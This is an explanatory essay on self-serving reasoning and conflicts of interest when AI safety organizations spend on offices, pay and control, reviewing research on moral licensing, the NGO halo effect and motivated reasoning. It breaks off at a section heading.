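# Self-serving reasoning when AI safety organizations spend on themselves

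## What it means for an organization to spend on itself

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Like other organizations, those working on AI safety spend some of their money on their own people, through pay, housing, meals and conference travel. Some of this spending is clearly necessary for the mission, but some mainly benefits the people who approve it, and they may sincerely believe that it is necessary too. Both psychology and charity law are relevant to how they come to believe this and what anyone can do about it.

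The director of a research charity with twenty staff might have to choose between two offices when the lease runs out. One costs $300,000 a year and is cramped and noisy. The other costs $500,000, is quiet, has a good kitchen, and is a few minutes' walk from the groups the charity works with. The staff cost $200,000 each, or $4 million in all, so the better office pays for itself if it makes them at least 5 percent more productive. If it makes them only 3 percent more productive, it wastes $80,000 a year. Nobody can measure the difference between 3 and 5 percent in the output of twenty researchers, so the choice depends on someone's judgment.

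The director can judge the spending on the office better than anyone else, because the director knows who works badly in noise, which candidates turned the charity down, and how often people cross town for a meeting. But the director knows these things from working there every day, which is also why the director would benefit from a better office. A distant donor wouldn't benefit, but wouldn't know about the noise either. The same problem is more acute with a raise in the director's own salary, since the director knows best what the job demands and receives every dollar of the raise.

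### Insiders, conflicts and self-serving reasoning

An insider is a person who can influence an organization's decisions and may gain from them, such as a founder, director, executive, senior employee or major funder. US tax law uses the word in much the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), insider status depends on a person's control or influence, whatever their job title, and a close professional relationship with a charity can be enough even without a job there.

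The director with the lease has a conflict of interest. The usual definition comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a "secondary interest" will unduly influence judgment about a "primary" one. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare, and a charity director's is the charity's purpose. Secondary interests include money, advancement, recognition, and favors to friends and colleagues, and most of them are legitimate. The term describes a person's situation rather than their conduct, so a conflict exists whether or not it affects a decision.

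People find it hard to accept that a conflict of interest can exist even when the decision is good for the organization. *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in charities* (2026), by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, describes a trustee whose husband, a decorator, offers to paint the village hall for half the usual price. The other trustees see a bargain and no problem. The trustee still has a conflict of interest and has to declare it, even if hiring the husband is the best thing for the charity.

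An organization that spends on itself may or may not be reasoning in a self-serving way. Self-serving reasoning, which is usually sincere, leans toward a conclusion because the conclusion benefits the reasoner. It is one kind of motivated reasoning, the general tendency to search for and weigh evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a small 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis that shows how little it takes to produce this bias. The experimenters told each participant that one person had worked seven hours at a task and another ten, and that the seven-hour worker had received $25, then asked what the ten-hour worker should get. Participants who thought they had worked the ten hours themselves answered $35.24 on average, compared with $30.29 among those who thought the other person had.

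The people who stood to gain gave the higher answer, which almost exactly matches the $35.71 that equal pay per hour would require. Equal hourly pay is a respectable principle of fairness. The people who stood to lose by comparison leaned toward another respectable principle, that two people who did the same task should get similar pay. Self-interest only had to help each group choose between good arguments. A director deciding between frugality and productivity also has good arguments on both sides.

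Self-serving reasoning can be sincere. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared partisans' public statements with their private judgments when they had clear incentives to be objective. The private judgments leaned the same way as the public ones, which suggests that the participants believed what they said. *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) argues that ethical lapses tend to begin as small decisions where professional principles are ambiguous. An office lease fits that description. The Charity Commission's *Unmanaged conflicts of interest increase risk of financial abuse in charities* traces most unmanaged conflicts in its casework to lack of awareness and few to deliberate wrongdoing, though a regulator's casework will underrepresent successful fraud.

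### Spending, pay and control

An insider can gain from an organization through its spending, through pay, or through control. It helps to distinguish these because the arguments for each are different.

An organization spends on itself when it pays for offices, travel, meals, retreats and events. Insiders enjoy these things without owning them, and usually share them with colleagues. The same things can also serve the organization's work, as when people make plans at a retreat in a pleasant place. The best-known dispute over this kind of spending concerns Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that a charity bought as a venue for meetings.

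Pay means salary, bonuses and, in a company, shares. It is easier to examine than a retreat, since an outsider can compare a salary with what similar employers offer. In AI safety, that comparison supports high salaries. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the large AI companies can offer extremely high wages, and a charity that wants the same researchers has to bid against them. Unlike salary, shares rise and fall in value with the company, so a person who holds them has a personal stake in every decision about how fast to build and what to sell, even decisions that don't seem to be about pay.

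Control is the least visible benefit because the person who gets it need not receive any money. It includes board seats, voting rights and the power to choose who receives grants, including friends. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now named Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. As part of the arrangement, the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety, which a funder might well want. The grant write-up (Open Philanthropy 2017) also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and a technical adviser to the foundation. This was a conflict of interest by any definition, though that doesn't establish whether the relationship affected the grant. Control can also lead to the other benefits, since whoever holds it has a say in later decisions about salaries and offices.

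### Fraud, error and justified spending

If the director had instead bought a sofa for home with the charity's bank card and entered it in the books as office furniture, that would be fraud. The director would be knowingly hiding the truth, which we can explain without a theory of bias.

Suppose the director rents a floor with forty desks because a funder has promised a grant that would double the staff, and the funder then backs out. The charity has wasted a lot of money, but this is an honest error. The director's comfort played no part in the forecast, and the director would have advised another charity to do the same.

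Or suppose the quiet office raises output by 8 percent, producing $320,000 worth of extra work for $200,000 of extra rent. The spending is then justified, even though the director enjoys the kitchen and has a real conflict of interest.

The director's reasoning is self-serving if they accept their own team's guess of 5 percent because the office is so attractive, when they would have asked another charity for evidence of the same figure. This difference in standards makes the reasoning self-serving even if the guess turns out to be right.

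From the outside, these last three cases look nearly the same. Messick and Sentis could detect a bias only by comparing the averages of two groups; they could not have shown that self-interest led any one participant to write down $35. The National Academies conclude that reliably inferring motives in a particular case is usually impossible, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Judging the decision instead of its circumstances, as professionals often recommend, does not always solve the problem. Many of the people a decision affects cannot judge it, those who can may be able to only after the damage is done, and many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on either side. Documents can therefore show that an insider faced a conflict, but a claim that the conflict swayed the insider is almost always an inference and should be made cautiously.

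### The organizations and the movement behind them

Research nonprofits most closely resemble the charity in the example. Redwood Research studies how to make AI systems safe, and METR tests what the most advanced models can do. They get most of their money from grants, and their largest expense is staff, so nearly everything they buy is in some sense for the people who work there.

Grantmakers supply the money, and one of them gives far more than the others. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. The next largest figure for 2025 is $60 million, from Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises other donors. For comparison, Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's total grants to the field up to 2023 at $330 million.

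Some charities host projects that are not yet, or never become, separate legal entities. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new groups, began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A hosted project doesn't have to set up its own board and accounts, but the people who decide what it buys may not be legally responsible for the spending.

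The founding documents of some AI companies also commit them to a public purpose. A nonprofit foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Insiders at such companies can hold shares worth far more than a charity salary.

Much of the AI safety world grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Campos and Schiff date the name to a group of Oxford academics in 2011. The movement's early causes included malaria nets and deworming pills, where a donor could count what a dollar bought. Its members also took up the risk of catastrophe from AI when most academics thought the subject was fringe and government agencies had little interest in funding it, so for years hardly anyone else paid for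 the work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives that early start as one reason the movement dominates AI safety but remains a small part of global health. Open Philanthropy began its program on AI risk in 2016. The movement supplied staff as well as money. METR, for example, hired people who had worked at Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours, a careers organization linked to the movement.

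### Why outsiders find the work hard to check

A charity that hands out malaria nets can count the nets and, with more effort, cases of malaria. An AI safety group's success is harder to measure. If the group succeeds completely, no catastrophe happens, but the same would be true if it had achieved nothing and the danger had never been great. Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental work, which can track water quality or carbon emissions, and note that extinction in particular leaves no past cases to learn from. Funders therefore rely on indirect indicators, and which ones they choose depends on where they already believe the danger lies.

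Sometimes it is unclear even whether spending helped or hurt. Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organization in the field, closed one of its core programs because of serious doubts about whether the program, which may have helped speed up AI, had done good or harm. People still argue over the OpenAI grant in the same way. Its critics say the $30 million helped OpenAI succeed and so hastened the danger. Its defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant at least bought some influence over safety. The argument is hard to settle because nobody knows what would have happened without the grant.

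Policy work is also hard to evaluate. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, a 2026 post, acknowledges that results can take years to arrive and that several groups usually work on the same issue, which makes credit hard to divide. The post still treats an organization's contentment with anecdote and intuition as a warning sign, and this seems right. An organization can be excused for imprecise estimates when results are hard to measure, but it should still look for evidence, and insiders who benefit from the uncertainty have the least reason to do so.

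That leaves expert judgment, and the experts often know one another. The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes researchers and funders who are friends and share offices and homes in a few cities. The founder of the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handle such ties in good faith, but the ties create at least the appearance of conflicts of interest.

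There are also few grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026, a Coefficient Giving staff member writes that most of the available capital depends on a "tiny number" of advisers, and that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. These advisers see private information about the groups they fund. They also increasingly recruit the founders of new groups, so the person assessing a project may have thought of it. One commenter objected that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, brings in temporary reviewers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars on common-sense grounds. If they do it well, the work is less opaque than it appears. The staff member replied that Coefficient Giving was wary of some groups on that fund's list because of specific information, and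 wondered whether reviewers with more time and context would have chosen differently. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the information that would settle it is private.

Scarce funding might otherwise limit what organizations spend on themselves, since a charity that must compete for every grant has a reason to keep its rent down, but that pressure may be easing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an announcement from August 2026, describes the new fund as a bet that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organizations to use it.

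## Whether doing good makes people behave worse afterwards

If money no longer limits what an AI safety organization spends on itself, its insiders have to restrain themselves. Many of them have already given something up for the mission, such as the salary they could have earned at an AI company. Some psychology research suggests that this sacrifice could make them less careful with the charity's money. This effect is called moral licensing, which means behaving less well after a good deed than one would have without it.

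Someone who volunteers in the morning and is rude to a waiter in the evening might have been rude anyway, so psychologists test for moral licensing by comparing two groups. One does something good, the other does something neutral, and both then face the same temptation. If the people who did good give in more often, that is licensing, and if they give in less often, psychologists call it moral consistency. There are good reasons to expect consistency too, since people who have just been generous may come to think of themselves as generous and keep it up.

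### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms for licensing. In the credits model, good deeds are like bank deposits and bad deeds are like withdrawals. A director who took a pay cut might see the quiet office as an indulgence that the pay cut has earned. In the credentials model, a person's good record changes how they interpret a doubtful act. The same director might reason that nobody who took a pay cut could be motivated by comfort, so the office must be for the work. The credentials model better fits sincere self-serving reasoning, because a director who relies on credits knows that the office is an indulgence.

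The idea of credentials comes from *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In one of its three experiments, 132 Princeton undergraduates first chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the best, with the highest grades and an economics degree from a prestigious college. Half the students got a version about sex, in which the best applicant was either a white woman or a white man. The other half got a version about race, in which the best applicant was either a Black man or a white man. The other four applicants were always white men. Most students chose the best applicant, and those who chose a woman or a Black man had, in a small way, acted without prejudice.

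After a few unrelated questions, the students imagined filling a second job in a setting that gave them an excuse to discriminate. In the version about sex, they ran a cement company and needed someone to bargain with building foremen. In the version about race, they were the police chief of a small white town where a Black officer had quit over hostile treatment. They then rated whether the job suited a man, or a white person, better than anyone else, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. Students who had earlier been able to pick a woman or a Black man averaged 4.8, and the others averaged 4.4.

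The students seemed to treat their first choice as evidence of their good character, even though anyone who wants a good employee will hire the best applicant. Monin and Miller also argue that credentials make people less afraid to act on a desire they already have, rather than giving them a new one. A student who already thought a man would do better at the cement company became more comfortable saying so. Similarly, a pay cut might make a director less embarrassed to ask for a nicer office they already wanted.

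### How well the effect has held up

Other researchers later reported licensing in charitable giving, cheating, shopping and environmental behavior. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect size, *d*, of 0.31. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With a *d* of 0.31, a random person who has done a good deed will behave worse than a random person who hasn't about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

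This effect is small, and there was already reason to doubt it. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, and the same research group had recently failed to reproduce a well-known result, published by Sachdeva and colleagues in 2009. In the original experiments, participants wrote a story about themselves using either flattering words such as "generous" or neutral words. Those who wrote flattering stories then offered less to charity or cooperated less in an imagined business dilemma, but each group had only 14 to 17 people. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated the work with 105 and 150 Dutch students and then with 940 Americans online, and found no licensing in any of the three studies. When they pooled their results with the originals, *d* was 0.07, not statistically different from zero. About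 half of their participants had ignored the instruction to write about their own traits, but there was still no effect when those people were excluded.

Publication bias could explain why an effect can seem well supported by 91 studies and then fail to appear in a large one. Researchers are more likely to submit, and journals to publish, studies that found something. This distorts the published results of small studies the most. With 15 people in each group, the averages have to differ by about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant, compared with 0.16 for groups of 300. If only significant results are published, the published small studies will all report large effects, whatever the true effect is, and their average will be large too.

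Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, found signs of this pattern in the licensing literature, where smaller studies tended to report larger effects. They also found mistakes. One dataset included the same study twice, with effects of 3.2 and 3.5, when its actual effect was about 0.5. After they cleaned the data, the average effect was 0.27. They then corrected for publication bias using two methods. The first fits a line relating each study's result to its precision and uses it to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would find. This gave -0.05, or no licensing. The second estimates how often nonsignificant results go unpublished and adjusts for the missing studies, which gave 0.18.

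Kuper and Bott suspected that -0.05 was too low and 0.18 too high. Both estimates have wide margins of error, which overlap between 0.06 and 0.16. When many laboratories repeated Monin and Miller's work with 3,134 participants, they found an effect of 0.15, at the upper end of that range. So licensing may exist, but its average effect is probably about half of what the 2015 review estimated, or less.

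The average also depends on which experiments a reviewer includes. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, point out that earlier reviews included only experiments whose researchers expected licensing. Those reviews left out similar experiments from other fields, such as one in which people who agreed to help promote a blood drive became more likely to sign up to give blood. Ferguson and her colleagues combined both kinds, for a total of 217 results. Good deeds reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured bad behavior, such as cheating, where the effect was 0.25. Good deeds did not reliably make people less generous or helpful. Taking an undeserved perk is bad behavior, so this finding is consistent with licensing among insiders.

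In their presentation *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues report an audit of the field in which they repeated 22 experiments, chosen at random from about 110 that could run online. They recruited two and a half times as many participants as the original researchers had. Of the 25 findings they compared, 73 percent had originally shown licensing. In the repeats, 8 percent showed licensing, 20 percent showed consistency, and 72 percent showed no effect either way.

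The 8 percent is two findings, one of them borderline. In the clear success, people who had earned income from a platform with a social purpose reported it less honestly. Of the findings the audit reproduced, this is the closest to the subject of insiders and charity funds, but one clear success in 25 attempts could easily be luck.

### Doing good in front of other people

The audit covered only online experiments, so it may have missed a kind of licensing that requires an audience. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared experiments where someone could see participants' choices with experiments where nobody could. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.51 when participants were observed and -0.01 when they were not. With an effect of 0.51, if someone who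 had done a good deed were paired at random with someone who had not, the first person would behave worse about 64 percent of the time.

This fits poorly with the usual explanation of licensing. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral self-licensing*, argued that good deeds make people feel secure about their own morality, a feeling that should affect them just as much when nobody is watching. Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing works through reputation, though they regard the evidence on self-image as inconclusive. They suggest that a good reputation is easier to keep than to build, so people who have already impressed an observer can be a little less careful about how they behave.

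The result is less secure than one would expect from the number of participants. Only 11 of the effects came from experiments with clearly observed participants (546 people), and the margin of error around 0.51 runs from 0 to 0.79. The observed experiments may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to observation. Monin and Miller had tested the question directly in their third experiment. Some students chose the Black applicant in front of one experimenter, and then a second experimenter, who didn't know about that choice, brought them the police questionnaire. These students averaged 4.8, almost the same as students who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.9) and well above students without credentials (4.2). That favors self-image over reputation as the explanation, but the experiment had only 30 students in three groups, so the 2025 analysis deserves more weight.

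The same analysis casts some doubt on the credentials explanation. If a good record works by making doubtful acts look innocent, it should have the most effect when an act is ambiguous and hardly any when the act is plainly wrong. Rotella and colleagues found no such difference, though they had to rely on their coders' judgments of which acts were ambiguous.

If licensing depends on reputation, a private feeling of virtue is a weak explanation for insider spending. Nobody else sees a researcher's private satisfaction in working on AI safety, and there is little evidence that it would lead to a larger expense claim. A well-known sacrifice, such as a director's low salary or a founder's promise to give away a fortune, is a better explanation. Colleagues who admire the sacrifice may ask fewer questions about an expensive hotel, and the director may come to rely on that. No experiment has tested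 this, however, and a public sacrifice could just as well make people more careful, because a director known for frugality can be called a hypocrite over a lavish retreat.

People may even seek moral credentials before doing something that could look bad. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) found that participants who expected to turn down a Black job candidate first tried to establish that they were not racist. This doesn't show that any particular pay cut or pledge has the same motive, since people also give things up because they want to help.

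In *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, Mullen and Monin (2015) reviewed when each effect appears. They concluded that people tend to keep behaving well after a good deed when they think about how it connects to their values. An organization with a strong mission probably encourages this way of thinking, which would make licensing less likely among its staff.

### When an employer gives to charity

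List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, looked for licensing among people doing paid work. They set up a firm, hired more than 1,500 workers, and told some of them about the firm's good works. In those groups, 24 percent more workers shirked their main duties. This increase is relative, so if 20 in 100 workers would otherwise have shirked, about 25 would shirk after being told about the good works.

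Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes the experiment, though with somewhat different figures. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and did not know they were in a study. They were paid partly in advance to transcribe images, and could cheat by keeping the money without doing the work or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. Some read that the firm would donate to UNICEF. Cheating was most common when the firm described the donation as made on the workers' behalf.

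This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the workers took money they had not earned. It is less clear that licensing was the cause. The firm did the good deed and the workers were strangers on the internet, so reputation can hardly have mattered much. The workers may have assumed that a charitable employer was rich or unlikely to complain. In a second experiment, List and Momeni moved part of the workers' wages to charity. Cheating rose by 25 percent when 5 percent of the wage went to charity and by 53 percent when 29 percent did, but workers might also have cheated more because they were paid less.

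A good cause can also improve people's work. Chicago Booth reports that Hedblom, Hickman and List hired 170 part-time workers for a data company and told only some applicants that the work would help underprivileged children. Mentioning the cause attracted 26 percent more interest, and the people who took the job because of it worked faster and longer hours. AI safety staff, who often choose their jobs for the mission, have more in common with these workers than with transcribers whose employer gives to UNICEF.

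The motive for a good deed also seems to matter. Yam and three colleagues surveyed managers and subordinates in China and the United States, and found that employees who helped coworkers felt more entitled afterwards only if they helped because of outside pressure, such as fear of criticism. If that is right, a researcher who took a pay cut out of conviction is less prone to licensing than one who felt pushed into it by colleagues.

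These experiments differ greatly from a board approving a director's salary. The student in Monin and Miller's experiment answers a hypothetical question a few minutes after a trivial good deed, whereas a board decides as a group, often over weeks, with legal duties and written minutes, and may know about years of real sacrifice. The slower process gives people time to reconsider, which might weaken licensing, but years of low pay might strengthen it because they are much better evidence of character than one sensible choice among five applicants. Laboratory research on taking money is of little help. Mazar and Zhong reported in 2010 that people who had bought environmentally friendly products later stole more, but Kuper and Bott cite a later attempt with 1,274 participants that found no licensing.

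### The NGO halo effect

Most research inside real charities has not been about licensing. Isabel de Bruin Cardoso, now a researcher at the Rotterdam School of Management, used to advise the United Nations and nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) on preventing sexual harassment and abuse. In *The NGO Halo effect*, de Bruin Cardoso recounts that these organizations typically had rules and programs that an auditor could check, but that these controls did not always work. De Bruin Cardoso began to wonder whether people who saw their organization as good assumed that everyone in it would behave well.

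According to the resulting theory, the NGO halo effect, people who glorify their charity's mission, morals and staff become more likely to commit or overlook misconduct. Unlike licensing, this doesn't require an earlier good deed, because an employee can already believe on their first day at work that the charity is special.

The theory has three mechanisms. In moral justification, people glorify the mission and so excuse questionable means because the end is so important. In moral superiority, they glorify the organization's morals and so put their own standards above the law or the norms that bind everyone else. In moral naivety, they glorify the staff and so see no need to check on colleagues they regard as good. If an organization holds a retreat at an expensive hotel, its director might say that the future of humanity is worth the bill (justification), or that expense rules are for people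 who care less about the cause (superiority). The board might never ask to see the bill because it trusts the director completely (naivety).

For *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023), De Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues interviewed 34 NGO staff and volunteers and collected 151 cases covering 17 types of unethical behavior. Some interviewees called their colleagues "heroes" and "angels." The researchers linked 92 percent of the cases to the halo effect: 45 percent to naivety, 25 percent to superiority and 22 percent to justification.

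The 92 percent figure is weaker support than it appears, because the researchers who proposed the theory also decided which cases fitted it. The mechanisms are broad enough to cover most misconduct. Someone who breaks a rule usually has an excuse or thinks the rule shouldn't apply to them, and if they get away with it for long, somebody probably failed to check. The researchers also collected only cases of misconduct. To show that admiring a charity makes misconduct more likely, they would have needed to know how often people who admire their charity just as much behave well.

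Later surveys come closer to doing this. De Bruin Cardoso developed a questionnaire that measures how strongly people glorify their NGO, and in two studies with 804 participants in total, stronger glorification was correlated with more unethical behavior. The cause could run the other way, since people who have cut corners for a charity have a reason to tell themselves that its mission is sacred. The surveys also depend on what people notice and are willing to report. If admiration keeps people from noticing their colleagues' misconduct, as the theory claims, the most admiring respondents will report too little of it, and the true link could be stronger than the surveys show. *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, a summary for practitioners of the research by De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein, states that blind trust in staff "significantly elevates" unethical behavior,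 but a correlation can't establish that.

Of the three mechanisms, naivety seems the most useful for understanding how organizations spend on themselves, because it doesn't require anyone to be greedy or even to reason badly about money. A board that thinks highly of its director may never ask what similar charities pay or whether there was a cheaper office. This fits the evidence that licensing depends on reputation, because in both cases people with good reputations face less scrutiny. But the theory grew out of work on harassment and abuse, where the wrongdoing is usually clear once it is discovered. Whether an office is too expensive is a matter of judgment, and the board's trust in the director may be partly deserved.

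None of these studies compares charities with companies, so we can't tell whether the halo is a special danger for charities or just what happens wherever people trust each other and nobody checks. People at a technology startup may also revere their mission and their colleagues, and companies have plenty of misconduct too. De Bruin Cardoso traces the halo partly to the non-distribution constraint, the rule that a nonprofit may not pay out its surplus to those who control it, because this rule makes NGOs look selfless to the people inside them. On that reasoning, the halo should be weaker at OpenAI and Anthropic, where insiders can own valuable shares, unless belief in the mission is enough to produce it.

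## How people come to believe what benefits them

Even if the board asks no questions about the better office, the director usually wants to decide honestly whether to rent it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gave the most influential account of how a wish can affect an honest decision. Kunda argued that people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The bias enters when they search their memories for support, because they don't notice that they would have remembered different things if they had wanted a different conclusion.

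In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers selected extraverts and introverts, then led some of each to believe that extraversion was an advantage and others to believe that introversion was. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the advantage. But in every condition, the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts rated themselves. People's wishes changed their opinions of themselves, but only within limits set by what they already knew.

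It is easier for people to believe what benefits them when the evidence is vague. Kunda cites research showing that people tend to think they are above average, more so on traits that could mean several things, such as sensitivity, than on traits with one clear meaning. The tendency shrank when researchers gave them a specific definition to use. Our director can't believe that the quiet office is the cheaper one, but can easily believe that it would make researchers 5 percent more productive, because productivity could also mean several things.

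### From the question to the answer

The bias can begin with the choice of question. A director who wants the office may ask whether there is a good case for it, which there nearly always is, while one who doesn't may ask what else the charity could do with $200,000 a year. The choice of comparison can also introduce bias. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) gives the example of people who excuse a politician they like because other politicians are no better, but judge one they dislike by how politicians should behave.

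When teachers' contracts are negotiated, both sides argue from what "comparable" school districts pay. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein studied these negotiations in *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996) and predicted that unions would pick better-paying districts than school boards would. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports that the negotiations, in Pennsylvania, did show a self-serving bias. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) notes the limitation that negotiators may have chosen their comparison districts partly as a tactic. An AI safety charity faces a similar choice when it sets salaries, because it can defensibly compare itself with either AI companies or other charities, which pay very differently.

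People also tend to seek out information that agrees with them and to remember it better, though Hutmacher and colleagues report that the effect on memory is small and that both effects vary a lot between studies. A director who wants to move offices may remember the job candidate who disliked the current one and forget how much good work the team has done there.

People examine unwelcome information more closely than welcome information, which can bias their conclusions even if every step is honest. Suppose the director's estimates of the gain in productivity are equally likely to come out above or below the break-even point. The director stops if the first estimate is high enough, but otherwise looks for something it left out and tries once more. This procedure gives a favorable answer three times in four.

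The director then decides how much to trust the evidence. Researchers have studied this step the most, and Hutmacher and colleagues think it gives the clearest examples of motivated reasoning, because people reliably judge information more favorably when they like what it implies. If staff say in a survey that they would work better in the new office, a director who wants to move may accept this as useful evidence, while one who doesn't may dismiss it as staff saying what they want.

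### Taking sides in a lawsuit

If researchers assign people a side at random, any consistent disagreement between the two sides must come from the assignment. Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues did this in 1995 with materials from a real Texas lawsuit. As Autor describes the design, one participant in each pair played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, for small sums of real money, and paid simulated legal fees for every five minutes they took. If they failed, they got the $30,560 award that a Texas judge had chosen. Before negotiating, each participant guessed the judge's award and could win a $1 bonus by coming within $5,000.

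Among participants who learned their role before reading the testimony, the motorcyclists guessed about $18,600 more than the drivers, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. Among those who learned their role only after reading the testimony and making their guesses, the gap was about $6,900, and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle. That smaller gap must have been chance, because nobody had a side when they guessed.

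The bonus gave everyone a reason to guess accurately, so the participants who knew their role had probably convinced themselves that their guesses were accurate. Telling participants about the bias in advance didn't help. Babcock and colleagues report that these participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

Knowing more about a case can make the bias worse. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, simulated labor disputes and found that giving negotiators background information about a dispute made their judgments of fairness more self-serving. A likely reason is that the extra facts gave each side more to build a case with. People can also show the bias when they act for someone else. Stark and Milyavsky summarize earlier research in which lawyers and law students, on average, made self-serving judgments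 of fairness when they represented a client.

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, because they gave more weight to the legal arguments on their own side. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis combining the evidence from both studies favored the hypothesis that there is no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, which seems generous, though the direction of the bias is better supported than its size.

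Insiders are always in the position of the participants who learned their role first. A charity's director already knows who will work in the new office when she reads about it, and a researcher thinks about fair pay while drawing a salary. If the experiments carry over to these settings, insiders' detailed knowledge also helps them build a self-serving case. This is an inference, since nobody has run the experiment with charity directors making decisions about leases.

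### Avoiding knowledge and using risk as an excuse

Sometimes the easiest way to protect a conclusion is to avoid checking whether it is true. In an experiment reported in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Kuang, Dana and Weber had participants choose between receiving $6 while a stranger received $1 and receiving $5 each. When participants could see all the amounts, 74 percent chose the equal split.

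In another version, participants could see only that the first option paid them $6 and the second $5. The stranger would get $1 from one option and $5 from the other, but participants didn't know which. They could find out for free by clicking a button, and 44 percent didn't click. Among participants whose hidden amounts matched those in the first version, only 38 percent chose the equal split. Many people who would have chosen fairly if they had known the amounts preferred not to find out.

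The groups compared had fewer than 20 people each, but the finding has held up. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment with extra controls for other explanations. Vu and colleagues (2023) later combined 56 results from 6,531 participants. On average, 40 percent avoided the information, and participants who could avoid it behaved altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often than those who received it automatically.

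An AI safety organization can also choose not to learn certain facts, such as what else its funder would have spent the money on, or how the staff's work changed after a move. But the information in the experiment was free and conclusive, whereas evaluating research is expensive and often inconclusive, so an insider who skips a major evaluation may just be saving money. It would be more suspicious if a director didn't call a similar charity that had recently moved to ask whether the move had helped.

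Uncertainty can also serve as an excuse when people know the odds. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, first measured how much money for the American Red Cross each participant valued as highly as $10 for themselves. Participants then valued lotteries that gave one of these two prizes with a chance of between 5 and 95 percent, and otherwise nothing. When they compared a lottery for the charity with certain money for the charity, they treated the risk much as they did when all the money was for themselves. When the comparison was between money for themselves and money for the charity, their attitude to risk changed in their own favor. They became warier of the charity's lottery when the certain money was for themselves, and more willing to gamble on their own lottery when the certain money was for the charity.

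Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2020) found that people used this excuse about as much when they didn't know the odds as when they did, and not knowing them is closer to the situation in AI safety. The results suggest that a director might accept a speculative productivity gain when it comes with a good kitchen, but reject an equally speculative research project as too risky. This inference is weaker than it may seem, because Exley's participants were deciding whether to give up their own money, while a director is spending the charity's.

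### When colleagues gain too

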